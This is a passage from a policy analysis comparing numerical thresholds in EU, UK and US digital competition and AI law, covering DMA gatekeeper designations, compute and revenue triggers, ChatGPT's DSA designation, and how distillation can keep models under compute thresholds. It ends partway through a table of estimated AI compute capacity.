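The user thresholds depend on definitions in an annex to the law. A company counts a person as an end user for a given month if that person used the service at least once that month. It should start with signed-in accounts, which carry the least risk of counting someone twice, and then estimate the number of users who weren't signed in. It averages the monthly figures over most of the financial year, which lets it exclude a month with abnormal figures.

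The annex defines "business user" differently for different types of service. For a search engine, it is any business with a website in the engine's index, so a general search engine easily exceeds 10,000. For a virtual assistant, it is a developer who makes an app or function available through the assistant. For a cloud service, it is a business that provides its own cloud services from the provider's infrastructure. A service can therefore have millions of paying customers but few business users under these definitions.

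A company might try to stay under 45 million users by dividing one service into several. Article 13 forbids this and lets the Commission designate the company anyway. Under the annex, services are separate if people or businesses use them for different purposes. A service that only has different web addresses in different countries still counts as one.

In 2023, Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission treated Safari as a single browser because people use it for the same purpose on every device. But it treated the iPad's operating system as separate from the iPhone's, which left the iPad system below the end-user threshold.

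Disputes like this resemble disputes over market definition in a merger case, but they matter less to the outcome. Dividing a service in two roughly halves its user count, but a service with 200 million users meets the threshold either way.

The Commission can revise the counting method through a delegated act, a regulation it makes under powers granted by the legislature. Changing the 45 million or €75 billion thresholds would require an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The law doesn't adjust the financial thresholds automatically, whereas the US reporting thresholds are adjusted each year for changes in gross national product. As share prices and sales grow, more companies will meet the EU's financial test without becoming larger relative to the economy.

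### What gatekeepers must do

Articles 5 to 7 contain the duties. Some apply only to certain kinds of service, but the main ones require a gatekeeper to:

- get users' consent before combining their personal data from different services
- let businesses charge lower prices elsewhere and tell customers about those offers
- rank its own products by the same conditions as similar products from other companies
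- let people remove apps, change default settings and install rival app stores
- give other companies free access to the operating-system and assistant features that its own products use
- let users take their data to another service
- share search data with rival search engines on fair terms
- make its messaging service work with smaller ones that ask for it

The Commission does not have to show that a practice has raised prices or excluded a rival. In an ordinary European competition case against a dominant company, it has to define a market and prove an abuse, a process that has often taken years.

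According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), a report on the law's first years, officials rely mainly on continuous discussion with gatekeepers and the companies that depend on them. By April 2026 they had also opened seven formal investigations into suspected breaches. Two ended in 2025 with fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Commission closed another after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open. The thresholds therefore let the Commission decide quickly which companies had duties, but there was still considerable disagreement about what those duties meant.

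### Services that met the thresholds and escaped

Seven companies notified the Commission in July 2023. On September 5 it designated six of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 22 services in total. The seventh was Samsung, whose only relevant service was the web browser on its phones.

Samsung avoided designation because Article 3(5) lets a company that meets every threshold argue, in exceptional cases, that it is not a gatekeeper. The company must submit its arguments with its notification, and the Commission may reject them within the 45 working days unless they "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, which should take about five months. To avoid designation, the company must still show that its service fails one of the three requirements. The law's preamble rules out arguments about market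 definition or a practice's efficiencies, both of which take up much of an American merger trial.

Companies have nonetheless won a fair number of these arguments:

| Service | Company | Commission's decision | In-depth investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | September 2023 | No |
| Outlook.com | Microsoft | September 2023 | No |
| Samsung Internet | Samsung | September 2023 | No |
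| iMessage | Apple | February 2024 | Yes |
| Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | February 2024 | Yes |
| TikTok Ads | ByteDance | May 2024 | No |
| X Ads | X | May 2024 | No |
| X | X | October 2024 | Yes |
| Apple Maps, Apple Ads | Apple | February 2026 | No |

That makes twelve services. The Commission designated 23 others because they met the thresholds: the original 22 and, in May 2024, the hotel-booking site Booking.com. The presumption therefore failed for 12 of the 35 services, or about a third.

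Bing has well over 45 million users in the EU but handles only a few percent of searches there, and a business that disappeared from Bing would lose very little traffic. The thresholds count Bing's users without comparing them to Google's. A market-share threshold would have distinguished the two search engines, but applying it would have required defining the market first.

The counting method adds to the problem. Several services in the table come preinstalled on phones or computers, and someone who opens Edge by accident once a month counts the same as someone who spends all day in Chrome. A threshold based on hours of use would probably have caught fewer of these preinstalled services, but it would have been harder to apply to services such as email.

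These false positives do much less harm than a mistaken merger ban would. The companies prepared a notification and, in five of the twelve cases, went through a market investigation, but they never had to meet gatekeeper duties for those services. Rivals may think some services were wrongly exempted. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, went to court in 2024 to contest the exemption for Edge, the browser Microsoft supplies with Windows.

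### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried and failed to rebut the presumption for its main service. It then took the Commission to the EU's General Court, which ruled in July 2024.

TikTok easily met the user thresholds. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so the Commission relied on its market value, which was well above €75 billion. ByteDance argued that this value came mostly from its business in China and was a poor measure of its impact in Europe. The court disagreed, reasoning that a high worldwide value, together with a very large number of European users, reflected the company's financial strength and its ability to earn money from those users.

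ByteDance also argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, the kind of company the law was supposed to encourage. It pointed out that TikTok had no wider family of services to lock people in, and that most of its users had accounts on other platforms. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but considered its position entrenched within a few years. By then TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and its young users in particular spent a great deal of time on it.

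The court held that, at the first stage of rebuttal, a company's arguments must make it highly plausible that the presumption is wrong for its service, not just raise a doubt. It found some mistakes in the Commission's reasoning but decided that they did not affect the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

Under the DMA, the burden stays with the company throughout, whereas in a US merger case it would have returned to the government once the company had produced enough evidence. The twelve exemptions suggest that companies can meet the standard for a service that is weak relative to its rivals. Gmail is the most likely exception to this pattern, since it is one of the most widely used email services in Europe.

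### Facebook Marketplace leaves the list

A designation can also end. The Commission must review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years and can do so earlier if the facts change substantially. In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to each other.

Marketplace far exceeded the threshold for end users, but Meta said the service was meant for private sellers. The company tightened its checks to keep businesses off the service, and the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 business users remained in 2024. It removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025.

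Meta had in effect got below a threshold by removing sellers. This changed the service itself, since a service with few businesses on it can do little to exploit businesses. By contrast, companies that restructure a payment to avoid reporting a merger leave the merger unchanged. But the sellers Meta removed lost a place to trade, and a rule meant to protect businesses that depend on a platform gave the platform a reason to exclude them.

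Marketplace remained subject to competition law after it lost the status. In November 2024 the Commission had fined Meta about €798 million, partly for tying Marketplace to Facebook. The case relied on the EU's ordinary ban on abuse of a dominant position, which the DMA leaves in force.

### Designation below the thresholds

Under Article 3(8), the Commission can also designate a company for a service that misses the thresholds, if it finds that all three requirements are met. This is called qualitative designation. The Commission considers the company's size, its users, the advantages it gets from data and scale, how hard it is for users to switch away, its other businesses, and any other relevant structural features. It must also take account of foreseeable developments, including planned mergers.

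Apple's iPad operating system was the first to be designated without meeting all the numerical thresholds. It had eleven times the required number of business users, but its end users fell slightly short of 45 million, which would have exempted it under a strict threshold. The Commission designated it in April 2024, after a market investigation, because its user numbers were likely to rise and both users and app developers found it hard to leave.

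The Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper before its position has become entrenched, if it foresees that this will soon happen. Article 17 then limits the company's duties to a shorter list, including those on switching, data portability and access to operating systems, and the Commission may impose only those needed to stop the company from entrenching itself unfairly. This could shorten the three-year wait for a fast-growing service, but it relies on a forecast, and experience with merger control suggests that companies would contest the forecast hard.

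The adopted EU text therefore limits the Commission's discretion only above the thresholds. A company above them can be fairly sure of designation unless its service is marginal, but a company below them can still be designated. The requirement of a significant impact on the EU market gives small companies some reassurance.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

The largest use of this power concerns cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power and storage instead of buying their own machines. On November 18, 2025, the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, although neither met the law's thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Earlier studies of cloud markets had indicated that both services held very strong positions, according to EUbusiness.

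Amazon and Microsoft far exceed the financial thresholds and were already gatekeepers for other services, so the obstacle was the user thresholds, which fit cloud computing poorly. Someone who watches a film that a streaming company stores on AWS is that company's customer and does not deal with Amazon. The annex counts only people who use the cloud service itself in return for payment of some kind, so AWS can support services that most Europeans use without having 45 million end users of its own.

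On June 25, 2026, the Commission told both companies that it provisionally considered them gatekeepers for these services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives its reasons, which correspond closely to the factors in Article 3(8):

| Factor | Provisional finding on AWS and Azure |
|---|---|
| Size | Largest and second largest cloud services in the EU, with significant turnover. Their capacity and investment appear to have outpaced competitors'. |
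| Users | Vast and entrenched customer bases |
| Cost of leaving | Customers appear locked in and face high switching costs |
| Other businesses | A large ecosystem, including AI tools and partnerships that now often decide which cloud a customer chooses |
| Position over time | Leading positions for many years |

The Commission found, for the first time in a designation, that AI is increasing demand for cloud services and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the extra demand within their own ecosystems. Both clouds sell access to AI models alongside computing power. Microsoft has a long-standing partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon has one with Anthropic. A company may pick a cloud for its AI models and then find it expensive to move everything else it has stored there.

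The announcement contains no market shares, switching costs or user numbers. Readers cannot check whether a customer base is "vast" the way they can check a published user count against the 45 million threshold. The announcement also does not specify how far below AWS and Azure a provider would have to be to avoid designation, and the 2025 investigations did not cover Google's cloud service, which analysts usually rank third. Such uncertainty is normal when regulators rely on judgement, but the thresholds were supposed to avoid it. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) also called the step unusual for a law built around hard numbers.

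Amazon objected that the EU already regulates cloud providers through the Data Act and that further rules could discourage investment in Europe, according to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. When the investigations opened, Microsoft had described the European cloud sector as innovative and highly competitive. Amazon is partly right about the Data Act, which gives customers a right to switch providers and, from January 12, 2027, forbids providers to charge them for switching. But the Act applies to providers of every size, and it does not stop them from favouring their own software or AI models, which the DMA forbids gatekeepers to do.

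The Commission replied in June that cloud services had become essential to European industry and to AI, and needed an open market. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, emphasised that the companies could respond before any final decision. They had the right to see the investigation file and reply in writing.

The Commission had also opened a third investigation in November 2025, into whether the DMA's existing duties, which mostly concern app stores, search engines and social networks, suit cloud computing. It covers obstacles to making clouds work together, the bundling of services, and one-sided contracts. If the Commission finds gaps, it can propose to update the duties by a delegated act. It could therefore designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers in cloud computing some time before anyone knows exactly what duties their clouds must meet.

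Under the law, the Commission should try to finish such an investigation within twelve months, which in this case meant by mid-November 2026. On October 2, Bloomberg reported that the Commission had drafted decisions to designate both services and planned to adopt them in November, though the date could slip. It did, and on December 4 *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (Hale, 2026) still described the two as possible gatekeepers. Two days later, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters designation was coming, but that the Commission had not announced it.

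If the decisions arrive before the end of December 2026, Amazon and Microsoft will have until June 2027 to comply, about 19 months after the investigations began. The first gatekeepers notified in July 2023 and had to comply by March 2024, eight months later. The investigations take longer partly because they require judgement. The eight months also leave out the three years for which the first gatekeepers had to meet the user thresholds before the shorter procedure could start.

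### The 2026 review and AI services

The European Commission had to review the DMA by 2026 and decide whether to ask for changes. In April it concluded that the law was working and needed no revision. The list then included seven gatekeepers and 23 services, after the Commission had added Booking.com and the iPad's operating system and removed Facebook Marketplace.

Its evidence of benefits is mostly a list of new products and choices. More than 40 companies had built services on the data that gatekeepers must now let users transfer. Alternative app stores had opened, smaller companies' browsers had gained users from screens that let people choose a browser, and a few messaging services could exchange messages with WhatsApp. Many people had refused to let gatekeepers combine their data.

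This shows that the duties changed some of what gatekeepers do. It is weaker evidence on whether the thresholds picked the right companies or whether consumers are better off overall. The duties had applied for only two years, the Commission was assessing a law that it had proposed and enforces, and some of the new products might have appeared anyway. Studies of US reporting thresholds compared similar deals on either side of a line, but there is no equivalent study of the gatekeeper thresholds yet, and there may never be one because so few companies are near them.

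The gatekeepers dispute the benefits. In September 2025 Apple called for the EU to repeal the law, complaining that having to open its systems to other companies made its devices less secure and forced it to delay new features in Europe. Google complained that changes to its search results had reduced the free traffic hotels and airlines got from direct links and benefited intermediaries. The Commission replied that it did not intend to repeal the law. The law already lets gatekeepers take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. In its review, the Commission accepts that compliance has costs and promises to keep them in mind.

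The DMA's thresholds apply to categories of service called core platform services, and the DMA does not list AI models or chatbots among them. The Commission made AI one of two priorities for its review of the DMA, along with cloud computing, and held a separate consultation on it. It decided not to ask for a new category because existing ones might be enough, and said that it might designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

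The law defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Legislators in 2022 had voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in mind. An AI assistant that books a table or searches someone's email fits the definition well. A chatbot that only writes answers fits it less well, and a company that sells access to a model for others to build into their products may not fit it at all. None of the 23 services on the list in April 2026 was a virtual assistant, so no decision had yet settled which of these products the definition covers.

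The business-user threshold could be the harder one to meet. An AI assistant might have 60 million monthly users in the EU, 4,000 developers who offer functions inside it, and 100,000 companies that pay to use the underlying model in their own software. Under the annex, only the 4,000 developers appear to count as business users, so the assistant would miss the threshold of 10,000 even though far more businesses depend on the company behind it. OpenAI publishes EU user figures for ChatGPT's search function under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, but nobody publishes a count of business users based on the DMA's definition.

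The three-year condition would also delay designation under the numerical thresholds. A service that first met both user thresholds in 2025 could not meet this condition until the end of 2027, by which time it could have gone through many generations of models. The Commission could use qualitative designation sooner, as it has for cloud computing, but would then have to argue its case factor by factor.

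Existing designations already cover some AI products. The AI-written answers in Google's search results, for example, are part of a service on the list. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do. One concerns access to the features that Google's AI assistant, Gemini, uses on Android phones. The other concerns sharing search data, including whether AI chatbot companies can claim it. Both were still open when the review appeared. This approach can prevent a gatekeeper from extending its position into AI, but it puts no duties on an AI developer that has no service on the list.

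### The British alternative

The United Kingdom relies less on its threshold than the EU does. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. Only companies with worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion are eligible, so the threshold is a safe harbour for companies below both figures.

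To designate a company above that floor, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power, looking at least five years ahead, and that its position is strategically significant. Exceeding the floor creates no presumption of either. A position can be strategically significant if, for example, the company is very large in the activity, many other businesses rely on it, or it can use its position to expand into other activities. The investigation normally takes up to nine months, and a designation lasts five years.

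| | EU Digital Markets Act | UK regime |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of meeting the thresholds | Presumption of gatekeeper status | The company becomes eligible for an investigation |
| Who has to make the case | The company, to escape | The CMA, to designate |
| Designation below the thresholds | Possible | Not possible below the turnover floor |
| Duties | One list for all gatekeepers | The CMA writes them for each company |

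The CMA made its first designations in October 2025, for Google in general search and for Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It could consider market position from the start, so it avoided cases like Bing's, in which a service met the EU's numerical thresholds despite a weak market position. Google handled more than 90 percent of UK searches, and that share was central to the CMA's decision on search. The drawback is that designation brings no immediate duties. The CMA has to draft, consult on and impose each requirement separately, and the company can dispute every one.

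The regimes' first decisions also treat AI differently. The CMA included Google's AI-written search results in the search designation but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep this under review as people's habits changed. To make that choice, it did not have to determine whether Gemini was a virtual assistant or how many developers used it.

The two authorities have moved closer together on cloud computing. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that AWS and Microsoft each had roughly 30 to 40 percent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating both for strategic market status. The Commission began its own investigations of the two companies' cloud services four months later, although neither service had met the EU's user thresholds.

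## Numerical thresholds already used in AI law

The DMA has no category for AI models, but other laws in Europe and the United States already impose duties on AI companies that cross a fixed numerical threshold. These thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the number of users of a service, so they measure capability or size. If all but one of the frontier AI developers closed tomorrow, the survivor's duties would stay the same because its compute and revenue from last year would not change.

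### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to European Commission guidelines (2025). If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

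A model belongs to this stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", a phrase that leaves a lot of room for argument. The Act therefore adds a number. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the current text, which presumes such capabilities in any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and FLOP stands for floating-point operations. A common estimate is

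training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The developer can check this against its hardware. If 20,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵.

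The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. This closely resembles the DMA's procedure for gatekeepers, which also places the burden on the company.

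The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered end users. Another criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Meeting this one criterion does not automatically classify the model as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

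The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left Articles 51 to 55 alone, so the threshold and the procedure did not change. On August 2 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

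The compute threshold is easier to change than the DMA's thresholds, which only the EU's legislators can amend. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission has been under pressure to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and the consolidated text of July 27 kept the original figure.

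### Compute and revenue in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers, and all three use the same two thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that began with California's law. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

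| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
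| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Same as California | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly outside audit | The legislature, with advice from a state agency |

California's two thresholds create two tiers of duties. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, any developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a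 single incident. The penalties section, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, mentions only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue therefore has some duties but faces no fine under that section for breaching them.

Illinois added an audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report. Large developers must also file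 a disclosure statement with the state from 2027, so Illinois will have a list of the companies that consider themselves covered.

None of these states lets an official alter the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Both are sensible criteria for any trigger fixed in advance, and few of the competition thresholds do well on both.

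The thresholds will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws have no formula for adjusting their thresholds, unlike the US merger-reporting thresholds, which are adjusted every year.

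### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The first numerical threshold to visibly affect a leading AI product was a user count. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on illegal content and other online harms. The DSA's strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission can adjust the figure if the population changes enough.

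The DSA requires online services to publish a user count every six months. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains how companies make these counts. As under the DMA, one visit in a month is enough for a person to count. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features, which look things up on the web, and averages the monthly figures over half a year. It reported 11.2 million in an early count and 41.3 million in the next, according to Search Engine Land. Growth then took it far past the threshold:

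| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 30, 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 31, 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 30, 2026 | 185.6 million |

The last figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, came after the designation, for which the Commission relied on the figure of 159.1 million. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission publishes such figures as companies report them and reserves judgement on the method. OpenAI warns readers not to use its count for any other purpose. But ChatGPT would have crossed the threshold even if OpenAI had overcounted by a factor of three.

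Classifying ChatGPT was the difficult part. OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on October 22, 2025, and Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* called designation hypothetical because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the matter the following April. Ten months after OpenAI published the figure, the Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer a question by searching the web. A merger case can stall in the same way while the parties argue over the relevant market, although here the company's size was never in doubt.

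The count leaves out people who chat with the model without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the search users only a slice of ChatGPT's European audience. The count also leaves out people who use an OpenAI model inside another company's software. It doesn't give a market share either, because the same person can be counted by several services. Google Search reported 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing 119 million, and someone who uses both of them and ChatGPT's search appears in all three counts.

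OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must assess the risks its service creates in areas such as elections, public security, fundamental rights, and the mental health and safety of minors, then act to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public record of the advertisements it shows.

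It is unsettled how far these duties extend to the rest of ChatGPT. The risk assessment must cover systems related to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Even if it doesn't, they expect the assessment to cover how the underlying model chooses and ranks its sources. They also think a DMA designation is more plausible than before, though ChatGPT would have to meet a more demanding test.

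The July amendments to the AI Act made the DSA threshold also affect who supervises AI systems. The Commission's AI Office now replaces national authorities as the supervisor of any AI system that forms part of a designated search engine or platform. This probably changes little for ChatGPT, since the AI Office also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model. It matters more for a popular chatbot that runs on another company's model.

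### How capability escapes a compute threshold

The case for counting compute is that models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But the compute needed for a given level of capability falls as developers find better training methods and better data. Suppose it halves every year, and a model with some dangerous skill took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024. An equally capable model would need 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, which no longer exceeds the EU threshold, and half that in 2027.

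This had begun before the EU rules applied. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model competed with the best American models of the time.

Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion, takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ is well below both thresholds,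 even if training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶.

The laws deal with part of this. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, includes the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning in a model's total compute, so the EU count would cover generating the teacher's answers, but it does not clearly cover the teacher's own training. California's definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but it mentions only changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A student trained from scratch doesn't fit that description well.

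Neither definition counts computation after training. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when they can use more computation. A company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, give it a hundred times the usual computation for each hard question, and stay below the European threshold. The European Commission could still designate the model individually, and according to its published answers on the Act, the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But the Commission must first learn that the model exists and what it can do, much as a competition authority with call-in powers must first hear about a small merger.

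These weaknesses call for different corrections. If the threshold exists to catch models that could do serious damage, efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because the same damage takes less compute each year. If it exists to single out the most advanced models of the day, it should rise as leading developers spend more. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that tens of models were about to pass the European threshold in April 2026 and calls it outdated for that reason. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the stricter class as the most advanced models at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact, which tends to support raising the threshold. California's legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but they conceded in the same statute that those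 companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this could require another law.

A higher threshold would exempt companies that are no longer at the frontier, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that first worried legislators. People who argue about the right number tend to conflate the aim of sparing those companies with the aim of regulating those models.

### What a developer knows before release

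The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will cross one, because it has to decide in advance how many chips to use and for how long. The two-week deadline in the AI Act relies on this, since it can start as soon as the provider knows the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law covers a company from the moment it begins training if it intends to use enough compute. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and its result depends on how hard the testers try.

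The timing matters most for models a company uses only internally. Such a model may write code or do research for months before anyone outside the company can use it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still cover models a company never releases. The American laws require large developers to provide regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A user count cannot trigger a duty of this kind, because a model used only internally has no outside users.

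A revenue threshold can also take effect late. Suppose a new company starts training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in June 2026. It begins selling access in October and earns $400 million by the end of the year, then $2 billion in 2027. Under the California law, it is a frontier developer from June 2026 but becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, because the threshold is based on the previous calendar year's revenue. For about 18 months, it need not publish a safety framework. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could remain exempt from that requirement indefinitely.

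Revenue, however, is the hardest of the three to disguise. Accountants already check it, and California includes the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary. The revenue test also exempts companies that could not easily afford the paperwork. But revenue indicates very little about what a model can do, and a test based on revenue alone would cover a supermarket chain that has never trained a model.

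User counts lag as well. OpenAI's published figure was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the next six, so its search service probably passed 45 million users in a single month at some point in between. The duties begin in January 2027, more than a year later. A company can also affect the count by choosing which feature it reports on, or by designing a chatbot that answers more questions without searching. To stay below the threshold by actually having fewer users, it has to accept a smaller product. Roblox, a gaming service designated on the same day with 46.6 million users, was close enough to 45 million for such choices to matter.

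A compute threshold is probably the easiest to evade by technical means. Distillation and longer thinking time are also good engineering, so nobody could prove that a company adopted them to avoid a law. Compute is also easier to conceal, because outsiders can see a website's popularity and a listed company's published accounts, but the size of a training run is usually a trade secret. Regulators can compare the compute a developer reports with the chips it owns or rents, though this works poorly for a company that trains several models at once.

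The American laws avoid some false positives by requiring a company to exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A supermarket chain falls below the first and a small laboratory falls below the second, so the fullest duties apply to few companies that plainly do not need them. Combining the thresholds does not reduce false negatives, because a company can avoid those duties by staying below either one. The AI Act uses a threshold for compute alone and lets the Commission add models that fall below it. The Act can therefore cover a capable distilled model that California's definition would miss, but only if the Commission chooses to use that power.

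## Whether a measure of AI concentration could trigger duties

The thresholds now in AI law apply to one model or one company at a time. A trigger based on concentration would have to compare each developer with its rivals, so somebody would need to keep measuring all of them on the same scale. Most of the public figures closest to such measurements come from the research group Epoch AI and the web-traffic company Similarweb, neither of which designed its estimates to carry legal consequences.

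### What someone could count

Computing capacity is the most natural common scale, since every frontier AI developer needs it to train models and run them for customers. Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that could do as many operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this number for five developers at the end of 2025. The shares in the last column are calculated from those estimates.

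| Developer | Estimated capacity (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% |
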